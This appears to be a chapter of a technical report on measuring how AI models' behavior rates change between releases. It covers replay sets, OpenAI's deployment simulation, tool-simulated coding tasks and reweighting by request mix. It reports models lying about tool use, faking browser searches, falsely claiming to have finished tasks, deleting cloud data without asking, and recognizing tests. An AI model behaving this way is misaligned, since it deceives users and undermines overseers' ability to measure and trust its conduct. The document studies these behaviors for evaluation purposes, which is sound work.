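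### Daily questions during an election

Outsiders usually have no access to live traffic, but they can repeatedly ask a model their own questions and look for sudden changes. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did this almost daily from July 23 to November 12, 2024, in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways. With some benchmark questions added, this made over 12,000 prompts, which they put to 12 models. Some questions, such as how the election process works, should get the same answer whatever is in the news. To compare free-text answers, the researchers converted each into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from the average answer to the same prompt.

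GPT-4o's answers changed abruptly on October 2, when OpenAI moved the name "gpt-4o" from a May version of the model to an August one. Answers from several Claude and GPT models also changed abruptly on September 3, but those from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. The September change was prominent in election predictions but absent from some other categories, and no known update explained it. The change in Claude's answers is especially odd because the researchers had requested fixed, dated versions of two Claude models.

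A change in the researchers' own software seems at least as plausible as two competing companies changing their systems on the same day. The version of Perplexity's model in the study also changed on September 3, though Cen and colleagues don't link the two events. A useful control would be an open model running on the researchers' own computers, with the same software sending the questions. If its answers changed on the same day, an update by an AI company could not be the cause.

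The September step also reflected little change in what the model meant. When asked to predict the vote by gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically said before the step that accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards it typically apologized and said it could not predict the result. The measured distance shifted, but the refusal rate on that question would have stayed the same.

Even at a temperature of zero, which should remove nearly all randomness, answers from models without internet access varied irregularly from day to day. Some of the search-equipped models reached the length limit before answering the question, which made their answers look more alike than they were. The researchers also used the companies' programming interfaces instead of the consumer chatbots, and the Claude Code complaints showed that the two can change separately.

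### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known study of this kind shows how much the results can depend on the choice of prompts. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a few narrow prompts had shown a change in behavior, not a loss of ability.

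The study's figures support much of this reply. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite. The paper gives the share as 99.7%, but the two parts it adds, 49.9% and 48.8%, make 98.7%. The June version was right on 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites, so a different mix of numbers could have produced almost any score.

The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version of GPT-4 provided and the June version mostly did not. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. Most of the 33-point drop therefore came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction.

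This criticism weakens claims about intelligence more than it weakens behavior rates, because a behavior rate is supposed to measure changes in behavior. The narrow choice of prompts is a bigger problem. Few people ask a chatbot about prime numbers, so the result does not show how much any rate changed in live use. Established benchmarks have the same weakness, even when repeated runs show clear changes. In *ChatLog* (2023), for example, ChatGPT's score on a reading test fell from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April.

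### How a set goes stale

A prompt set drawn from live traffic is better at first, but it becomes less representative as traffic changes. In the two-category service, a set drawn before the launch would still give a model effect of −0.4 points when the effect on current traffic was −1.0, because it contains too few of the personal requests on which the new model is better. It would also contain no examples of any kind of request that first appeared after it was drawn.

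In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how much real prompts differ. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users agreed to the release of their conversations in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They divided the English opening messages by time, by region, and by user group, which depended on how early people joined and how much they wrote.

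They then trained three small open models on 27 different selections of these prompts and OpenAI's replies, making 81 models. They tested these models in 192 situations where the test prompts came from a later period, another region or another user group than the training prompts. GPT-4o compared each model's replies with those of a model trained on prompts from the same source as the test, and judged which were better. MAUVE, in the table, is a similarity score that approaches 1 when two collections of text are alike. Random selections from WildChat scored 0.96.

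| Training and test prompts differ by | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The "73% average loss" in the paper's abstract means that the models lost 73% of these comparisons on average, not that their performance fell by 73%. For time alone, the disadvantage was modest. The result for user groups is puzzling because the models lost about twice as often, even though the groups' prompts were more alike than prompts from different periods. Something other than prompt similarity, at least as MAUVE measures it, must have contributed.

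The experiment also concerns outdated training data, so its loss rates do not show how wrong an outdated replay set would be. The similarity scores are more relevant because they show that prompts changed clearly within about a year. In a small sample that Seegmiller and Preum read themselves, later prompts tended to be longer and give more explicit instructions about format.

### Testing new models on old conversations

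OpenAI used WildChat to check how well old conversations predict current behavior rates. Williams and colleagues had three recent models write a new final reply to each of 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the resulting rates with those in live ChatGPT traffic after each model's release. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent ChatGPT traffic. This is a good result for conversations that were two to three years old. The WildChat test also revealed a new failure in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Sheahan and Carroll report a similar rate of this failure in live use.

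WildChat was less useful for comparing versions, which is the main purpose of a replay set. Rates on its prompts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower live rate only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The age of the prompts may not fully explain the errors, because the live rates also reflect changes in users between releases.

Predictions were much worse for six behaviors that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. These behaviors include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that is incomplete. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

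The paper and the blog post give different figures for some of the same measurements:

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Average error for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, all behaviors | 2.44 times | Roughly 3 times |
| Average error for misalignment behaviors | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| The same, when the grader cannot see the model's reasoning | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

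Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences to the additional models. Their list of behaviors also differs slightly, and "roughly 3" may be a looser description of 2.44. They add that 95% of predictions fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the live rate, a factor of about eleven, so individual predictions can be much further off than the average.

The post reports that errors for the six agentic behaviors are about 37 times larger than for the others, which is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment behaviors. Six of those eight are agentic, so the average for those six cannot be much above 5. The two figures must use different calculations. The post calls the larger one "raw", and a simple average of ratios can become enormous if one or two rates are close to zero. A second measure, which allows for the noise in small counts, also showed significantly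 larger errors for agentic behaviors, so the weakness is well supported, but the factor of 37 should not be taken literally.

### Leaks, tuning and deleted conversations

A replay set can also fail if developers train on it. Companies often train models on real prompts. Williams and colleagues sampled only users who allow this training, so the conversations available for testing could also be used for training unless the developer deliberately separates them. Any company can train on a public set such as WildChat. A model that has learned good replies to those prompts will have a lower rate on the set than in live use.

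A developer can tune a model to the prompt set without training on it. Suppose it tests twenty equally good candidates, and the randomness of their replies gives each measured rate a standard error of 0.2 points. If it releases the candidate with the lowest rate, that rate will on average be about 0.37 points too low, almost as large as the real improvement in the earlier example. The developer can guard against this by holding back a random part of the set for the final comparison only. If the new version improves much more on the prompts used in testing than on those held back, leakage or tuning is the likely reason.

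Privacy rules limit how long a developer can keep a prompt set, because retention periods run out and people may delete a conversation or withdraw permission to use it. If a prompt must be deleted, the developer should drop it from every version's results, including those already calculated, so that all versions still have the same prompts. Even then, the set may become less representative, because people probably delete sensitive conversations more often than ordinary ones. Asking users for explicit consent, as WildChat did, allows longer storage but selects people who are willing to share. Removing personal details from prompts also helps, though a rewritten prompt may provoke the behavior less often than the original.

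### Replacing a set without breaking the series

The developer eventually has to replace the prompt set. If it does so at the same time as a model launch, each model will have answered only one of the two sets, so a difference between their rates could come from the model or from the prompts.

The developer can solve this by using both prompt sets for a while and running both models on each, which gives results for all four combinations of model and set. The comparison between sets is less precise than the comparison between models, because the two sets have no prompts in common. Alternatively, the developer can replace a quarter of the prompts every three months. Each set then shares three quarters of its prompts with the previous one, and the developer can use those for a paired comparison.

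Developers should not add up effects measured on successive prompt sets. If one release lowers the rate by 0.4 points on the first set and the next lowers it by 0.3 points on the second, the total of 0.7 points does not measure the improvement on either set. To measure progress over both releases, the developer has to run the oldest and newest models on the same prompts, which is a good reason to keep the old weights.

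## Re-running logged conversations with a different model

A fixed prompt set becomes outdated because the developer draws it only once, whereas re-querying draws a new sample of conversations before each release. The developer takes a recent conversation that the old model handled, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. The part before the cut is called the prefix. If the prefixes are a fair sample of the old model's traffic, the new model's rate on them estimates R(M₁, P₀), the rate of the new model on the old inputs.

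OpenAI has done the most thorough public testing of this method, which it calls deployment simulation. Three of its researchers described evaluations built from production traffic in a December 2025 blog post. Williams and colleagues developed the method further in a June 2026 paper, which uses slightly refined versions of the post's categories of misaligned behavior.

### From old conversations to a forecast

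The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample user messages evenly from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each message and everything before it, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in a setting as close to live service as possible.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking.
4. Grade the replies for each known behavior. The resulting rate is the forecast for the candidate's live rate.
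5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's live traffic and compare.

The simulation produces only one reply per conversation, so it does not capture how users would have replied differently to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X's replies to prefixes from the deployment of model Y. The arrow points from the model that writes the replies to the source of the conversations. The share of those replies that show a behavior is r(X → Y), while r(X), with no arrow, is the live rate after X's release. With GPT-5.2 as the old model and GPT-5.4 as the new one, the four cells from the earlier table become:

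| Rate | Model that writes the replies | Source of the prefixes | Cell it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(5.2 → 5.2) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2's traffic | R(M₀, P₀) |
| r(5.4 → 5.2) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's traffic | R(M₁, P₀) |
| r(5.2 → 5.4) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4's traffic | R(M₀, P₁) |
| r(5.4 → 5.4) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's traffic | R(M₁, P₁) |

The forecast for GPT-5.4 is r(5.4 → 5.2). The two rates on GPT-5.4's own traffic have to wait until people have used GPT-5.4.

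Although the logs already contain GPT-5.2's replies, calculating r(5.2 → 5.2) helps detect environment mismatch, which is any difference between live service and the environment in which the developer regenerates replies, such as a missing tool or file. If GPT-5.2 shows a behavior at one rate in live use and at another when it answers the same kind of prefix again, the environment must have changed its behavior. M includes the tools and settings, so a poor simulation in effect tests a slightly different system from the one users meet.

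### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts for 20 behaviors before looking at the live results, which came from about 700,000 conversations.

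Forecast errors are measured as factors, so if the live rate is 20 per 100,000, forecasts of 10 and 40 are both off by a factor of 2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. According to the summary, the method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

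The simulation was best at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the adversarially chosen set described earlier, cover nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and help with violence. Over the three releases, the rates of these kinds of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the prompts in seven. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the prompts predicted no change because no model gave an unsafe reply to them. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the prompts nine times, which is little better than guessing. Across all 20 behaviors, including those the prompts do not cover, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of the large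 changes.

Across the three releases and 20 behaviors, forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the behaviors range from a few cases per 100,000 replies to several hundred, and any forecast that separates common behaviors from rare ones will have a high correlation. Williams and colleagues don't check this, but their published rates for GPT-5.4 make it possible. The simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with GPT-5.4's live rates, and GPT-5.2's old live rates have a correlation of about 0.87 with them. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

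### No overall gain over last period's rate

The preregistered test by Williams and colleagues gave the same result. They compared the simulation with a baseline that assumed each behavior would be as common under GPT-5.4 as under GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the live count, then averaged the scores over the 20 behaviors. The simulation scored better on 11 behaviors, but its average was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the simulation would occur about two thirds of the time.

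This kind of score gives the most weight to common behaviors and large misses, so a few categories largely decide the average. These five show how varied the results were, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
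| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But encouraging emotional reliance became two and a half times as common, although the simulation predicted a slight fall. Calculator hacking, the fake browser searches also found in WildChat, was 21 times as common as predicted. It is also the method's best success at finding a new behavior, because Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have discovered it in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before that model's release.

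For behaviors whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than the baseline in 8 of 11 cases. This comparison favors the simulation, because the baseline forecasts no change and so is off by at least that factor in all 11 cases. Before a release, a developer knows only which rates the simulation predicts will change, not which ones will. In the published figures, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviors, and the live rate then moved in the predicted direction for five of them.

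Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before they first looked at the outcomes. They then found two errors in the baselines, and correcting each one made the baselines stronger. One error was a typo that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

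| Stage | Better than last period's rate | Better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, before outcomes were seen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Williams and colleagues could not have fitted the April forecasts to results they had not seen. They say the corrected comparison with Challenging Prompts should not count as a confirmed result, even though its p-value is below 0.05. But anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which were not significantly better than either baseline.

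### Changed inputs or an unrealistic setting

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model send different requests, or because the simulated setting differs from live service. Once GPT-5.4 had its own traffic, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by running it on its own prefixes. In ratios,

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)] × [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

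The left-hand side is the whole forecast error. The first bracket compares the same model in the same simulated setting on two sets of prefixes, so it isolates the change in inputs. The second bracket compares GPT-5.4's live rate with its simulated rate on its own prefixes, so it isolates the mismatch between the simulated and live environments. The two parts can cancel, so a forecast can be exactly right by accident, as it would be if new inputs doubled a rate and the simulated setting also doubled it.

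The largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect simulated environment, the worst error for any of the 20 behaviors would have been about a factor of 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so these differences must account for a factor of at least 8 (21 divided by 2.5).

Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the mismatch arose because they generated the replies with different software than live users get, which they have since corrected. A missing or unrealistic browser could also have contributed to the mismatch for calculator hacking, since that behavior depends on having a browser. But poor simulation of tools cannot explain all of the mismatch, because the forecast for lying about tools was off by only 4%.

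OpenAI calls the result good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than predict how requests will change. But the prefixes in this test were fairly recent. GPT-5.2's conversations ran from December 11 to January 31, and GPT-5.4's from March 12 to March 26. Williams and colleagues caution that their results provide no evidence about releases that suddenly let users do something new. They also suggest using only the latest conversations, partly because many rates varied from week to week under a single model.

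### Where the rise in hateful content came from

The same kind of ratio can divide a change between two live rates. For any old and new model,

r(new) / r(old) = model ratio × input ratio × mismatch ratio

where

model ratio = r(new → old) / r(old → old)

input ratio = r(new → new) / r(new → old)

mismatch ratio = [r(new) / r(new → new)] / [r(old) / r(old → old)]

The model changes first here, so the input ratio includes any interaction between the model change and the input change. The mismatch ratio is 1 if the simulated setting distorts both models' rates by the same factor.

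Hateful content rose from 17.8 per 100,000 replies under GPT-5.2 to 39.0 under GPT-5.4, a factor of 2.2. In simulation it rose from 14.3 to 25.1, a factor of about 1.8. Williams and colleagues publish these four rates but not the division that follows. They identify 25.1 as r(5.4 → 5.2) but don't say which prefixes produced the 14.3. The 14.3 is almost certainly r(5.2 → 5.2). It can't be the earlier forecast for GPT-5.2, r(5.2 → 5.1), because that was 27.6.

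On that reading, the model ratio is 25.1 / 14.3 = 1.76, and 2.19 / 1.76 leaves a factor of 1.25 for changed inputs and mismatch together. Separating the two would require r(5.4 → 5.4), which the published tables don't give. If the setting distorted both models' rates equally, the whole 1.25 would be due to inputs. Since 1.76 is larger than 1.25, most of the rise seems to come from the model.

The leftover factor might also be due to chance. Each sample has about 200,000 replies, except GPT-5.4's live sample, which is larger. If we treat the samples as independent and allow only for chance, the leftover factor ranges from about 0.7 to 2.2 and the model ratio from about 1.1 to 2.8. The data are good evidence that GPT-5.4 produced more hateful content than GPT-5.2 on the same conversations, but they can't show how much the inputs contributed.

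Of the 13 large changes that Challenging Prompts also covered, the simulation got the direction wrong only for sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. In simulation the rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8, while the live rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. The later comparison with GPT-5.4 contains another simulated rate for GPT-5.2, 100.3, which by the same reasoning should be r(5.2 → 5.2). This makes all three ratios available:

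- model ratio: 37.8 / 56.2 = 0.67
- input ratio: 100.3 / 37.8 = 2.65
- mismatch ratio: (88.7 / 100.3) / (53.0 / 56.2) = 0.94

Their product is 1.67, which matches the live increase. GPT-5.2 produced a third less of this content than GPT-5.1 on the old conversations, but it produced the content much more often on its own conversations than on the old ones. If this is right, the simulation measured the model effect correctly but failed as a forecast because the inputs changed. The counts are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain either ratio. If OpenAI revised its simulation software between the two runs, that could explain part of the 2.65; Williams and colleagues do not say whether both runs used the same version.

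An input ratio of 2.65 is slightly above the largest input error for GPT-5.4, so inputs may matter more at some releases than at that one. Part of the ratio may also come from GPT-5.2 itself, because a prefix contains the old model's earlier replies as well as the user's messages. Suppose GPT-5.2 agrees to begin a romantic story where GPT-5.1 would have declined. GPT-5.2's logs then contain half-written romantic stories that GPT-5.1's logs lack. Re-querying counts these stories as inputs, even though GPT-5.2 helped write them.

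### Comparing one simulation with another

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model's release, warns that the estimates are sometimes significantly biased, because GPT-5.4's simulated rates differed from its live rates on the same kind of traffic. Comparing simulated rates only with other simulated rates reduces this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released together, by comparing r(5.6 Sol → 5.5) with r(5.5 → 5.5), so a distortion that affects both models equally cancels out.

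Harassment at the previous release shows the difference this makes. Comparing GPT-5.2's live rate of 56.0 per 100,000 with the forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 suggests a fall of a third. But GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6, so comparing the two simulations predicts almost no change. The live rate rose slightly, to 63.4 for GPT-5.4.

From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%). It also predicted about 40% fewer disallowed responses on mental health and about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI counted a change as significant if its p-value was below 0.1, without adjusting for the number of behaviors it tested. At that threshold, an average of one in ten unchanged behaviors would be counted as changed.

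OpenAI also measured the remaining mismatch by running GPT-5.5 on its own prefixes. For disallowed content, the resulting rates differed from GPT-5.5's live rates by a median factor of 1.2, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. For misaligned behavior, the median factor was 1.5, and several differences were too large to be due to chance.

Mismatch does not cancel out if it affects the two models differently. Before re-running conversations, OpenAI removes details that could identify users. When the simulation predicted more fabricated facts under GPT-5.5 than under GPT-5.4, OpenAI suspected that this removal was causing false alarms and might affect the two models to different degrees. The removal could also have distorted the forecast for GPT-5.4, whose live rate of fabricated facts was two and a half times the predicted rate, though Williams and colleagues do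 not make that connection.

Frequent repairs to the simulation have also made its forecasts harder to check. The forecasts for GPT-5.5 should have been the next real test after GPT-5.4, but OpenAI had changed the software so much in the meantime that it could not fairly compare them with GPT-5.5's live rates. It promised to make such checks a priority in future. Keeping the old version of the software and running it once more after each release would be a simple safeguard.

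### When the model uses tools

Chat conversations are relatively easy to re-run because most of what the model needs is in the text. A coding agent, which works on files and runs commands, also depends on things outside the conversation, and one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. By the time the developer re-runs the task, the files may have changed, a website may show different results, and a service that was down may be working again. If the new model issues a command that the old one never tried, the log contains no result for it.

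Letting the new model use the real systems would be dangerous. An unreleased model might delete data or send out confidential information, which is the kind of harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead have a second language model imitate the tools. When the model under test issues a command, the tool simulator writes the response that the real tool would plausibly have given. They give it four kinds of help:

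- **The original conversation.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any temporary failure. This matters because unexpected failures often lead to misbehavior.
- **A copy of the code.** The simulator has the files as they were at the time, in an isolated container where it can run commands and report the real output.
- **A database of earlier tool calls.** It can look up what a particular tool's responses usually look like.
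- **Read-only access to network services.** It can look information up but cannot change anything.

The test used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 redid it while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4 judge was then given the shared prefix with the real and simulated continuations and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no extra help, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

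A score near 50% can mean that the simulation is good or that the judge is weak. The researchers tried to guard against a weak judge by alternately improving the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. In later releases, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol. It chose the simulated version less often, in 42% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol itself and 42.6% for its successor in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Either a better judge or a less convincing simulation could explain the lower scores.

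For measuring behavior rates, a simulation's accuracy matters more than its realism. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding work with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behavior were just about within the margin of error of the live rates. This is encouraging, but re-running the same model is the easiest case, because it tends to repeat the same calls and the simulator can then copy the original results. A new model that works differently gets more invented responses, so the simulation is probably least reliable where the two models differ most.

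OpenAI has used the method to compare models on its employees' coding work before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it drew the prefixes from a mix of work by GPT-5.5 and an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then ran both models on all of them. This measures the model effect on a blend of old and new inputs, much as Kitagawa's average does. GPT-5.6 Sol more often than GPT-5.5 took actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI reports that it saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company.

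In the same kind of test on 54,218 tasks, a monitoring system flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replies for actions of that severity or worse, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The 53% difference is too large to be chance. Each model used its own system prompt, so the figure reflects the whole system and not only the weights. OpenAI used only tasks whose files it could reconstruct, and it warns that work inside the company differs from the public's use. The result is therefore better evidence about which model is safer for OpenAI's engineers than about how often such actions occur in ordinary use.

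### Whether the model can tell it is a test

If a model recognizes a test, it may behave better than it would with real users, which would make the forecast rate of bad behavior too low. Re-run conversations should be harder to recognize than invented ones because real people wrote them. Williams and colleagues checked this by showing complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each was real use or a test. It classified 5.38% of live conversations and 5.12% of re-run ones as tests. For conventional tests, including coding problems, mathematics competitions and tests for scheming, the figure was at least 98.9%.

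The live conversations mistaken for tests mostly involved people who were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. Conventional tests were recognizable by exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and found them in 0.018% of live conversations and 0.007% of re-run ones.

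The results are less reassuring for coding work with simulated tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the re-run tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. The original work came from several models, so some of the difference may reflect how readily each model mentions such suspicions. For this reason, OpenAI puts more trust in the judge's 42.6%. But that figure measures how real the transcripts look to another model, and Astra may notice things the judge misses.

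OpenAI also repeated the comparison after excluding tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so stated suspicion of being tested does not explain its lower rate. This check cannot detect suspicion that a model does not write down.

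## Reweighting traffic to a common mix of requests

To reweight traffic, the developer counts some logged conversations more and others less, so that two periods have the same mix of requests. This needs no new queries, so it works even if the old model has been retired. Every reply comes from live service, so there is no environment mismatch and no need to build a realistic copy of the service, as re-querying requires. Reweighting can also cover whole conversations, including how users really responded, while re-querying usually produces one reply per conversation. However, the developer has to assume that conversations of the same kind were alike in both periods.

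### Weighting by category

The simplest version is direct standardization, which also comes from demography. Each category's weight is its share of the old traffic divided by its share of the new traffic. In the two-category service, coding fell from 80% of requests to 50%, so each new coding request gets a weight of 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6. Personal requests grew from 20% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4. The new period's rate of 2.5% then becomes

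0.50 × 1.6 × 1% + 0.50 × 0.4 × 4% = 1.6%

This estimates R(M₁, P₀), the new model's rate on the old inputs. The developer can also reweight the old logs to match the new mix, with weights of 0.625 for coding and 2.5 for personal requests. That changes the old period's rate from 2.0% to 3.5%, which estimates R(M₀, P₁). The developer can therefore estimate both crossed cells from the two sets of logs, even if neither model still runs.

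### From categories to single conversations

The same idea works without categories. Each new conversation with input x gets the weight

w(x) = p_old(x) / p_new(x)

where p_old and p_new measure how common such an input is in each period. Statisticians call this the density ratio. The reweighted rate is Σ w(xᵢ)yᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ), where yᵢ is 1 if the grader flagged conversation i and 0 otherwise.

Almost no conversation occurs twice, so the developer can't find these frequencies by counting. Instead, it can pool inputs from both periods and train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that an input came from the old period. By Bayes' rule,

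w(x) = [π(x) / (1 − π(x))] × (n_new / n_old)

The last factor corrects for unequal sample sizes. Suppose the pool contains 3,000 old and 1,000 new conversations from the two-category service. It then has 2,400 old and 500 new coding requests, so the odds that a coding request is old are 4.8. Multiplying by 1,000 / 3,000 gives 1.6, the same weight as before. For personal requests the odds are 600 / 500 = 1.2, and the weight is 0.4.

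These weights depend on the classifier's accuracy, and small errors change them most when the classifier is nearly certain. A probability of 0.98 gives odds of 49 and 0.99 gives odds of 99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles the weight. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) shows this instability even with a single input variable. According to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), a sufficiently good classifier gives usable weights after truncation (capping the largest ones). The cap reduces noise but leaves the two mixes slightly different.

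### Choosing what the classifier sees

The classifier needs a manageable description of each conversation, such as a set of request categories or a text embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) allows any such description, z, to replace x. The method then separates changes in z from changes in everything else. If requests change in a way that z does not record, that change counts as part of the model effect.

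An experiment by Cai and colleagues shows how much the choice of description, z, can matter. Two classifiers of satellite images, both trained on images from before 2013, lost about the same amount of accuracy on images from 2016 onwards, 7.4 and 7.0 percentage points. Cai and colleagues used each classifier's own internal features as z. With the ordinary classifier's features, changed inputs accounted for the whole 7.4-point loss. The other classifier had learned features that look alike in both periods. With those features, changed inputs accounted for only 1.7 points, and a changed relation between features and correct answers accounted for the other 5.3. Similarly, an embedding that doesn't capture differences between old and new requests could make a change in users look like a change in the model.

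### How much data the weights use up

Weighting usually makes an estimate noisier, because the heavily weighted conversations have more influence. The standard measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

In a sample of 1,000 new conversations split evenly between coding and personal requests, 500 have a weight of 1.6 and 500 have a weight of 0.4. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 1,360, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,360, or about 735.

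This figure is a rule of thumb, since it ignores where the behavior occurs. Weighting 1,000 old conversations to the new mix gives an effective sample size of 640, but the resulting estimate of 3.5% has a standard error of about 0.86 points, which is what an unweighted sample of about 460 would give. The error is larger because the estimate depends mostly on 200 personal conversations, which have the largest weights and the highest rate of the behavior. Developers will often have this problem when they want to know how a rare, risky kind of request affects the rate.

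### Requests with no counterpart

Reweighting needs overlap, which means that every kind of request in one period also occurs in the other, because weights can make a rare kind of request count for more but can't supply a missing one. Suppose a tenth of the new traffic is agent tasks that the service did not offer last year. Weighting the new logs to the old mix gives these tasks a weight of zero, which is correct because nobody sent them last year. Weighting the old logs to the new mix fails because the old logs contain no such tasks.

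If the old model's rate on the other nine tenths is 3.5%, its rate on the whole new mix could be from 3.15%, if it would show the behavior on none of the agent tasks, to 13.15%, if it would show it on all of them. For a behavior that occurs a few times per 100,000 replies, a range ten percentage points wide is useless. The effective sample size does not reflect this problem, because it depends only on the logged conversations.

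Describing requests in more detail makes overlap harder to achieve. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines the requirement that the probability of belonging to either group stays between fixed limits, such as 10% and 90%. With those limits, no classifier could identify the group correctly more than 90% of the time. The paper proves that for this requirement to hold as the number of features grows, the average difference between the groups' means must shrink towards zero, unless the features are strongly correlated.

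Conversations are unlikely to meet this condition, because text is full of clues to its date, such as news events and the names of new products. A classifier that uses these clues will produce extreme weights even if the clues have nothing to do with the behavior. The developer can keep only the features that might affect the behavior, but risks dropping one that does.

### A mix that both periods share

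Cai and colleagues' remedy is to compare the two periods only on the kinds of input that are reasonably common in both. They define a shared distribution S, in which the share of input x is proportional to

p_old(x) · p_new(x) / [p_old(x) + p_new(x)]

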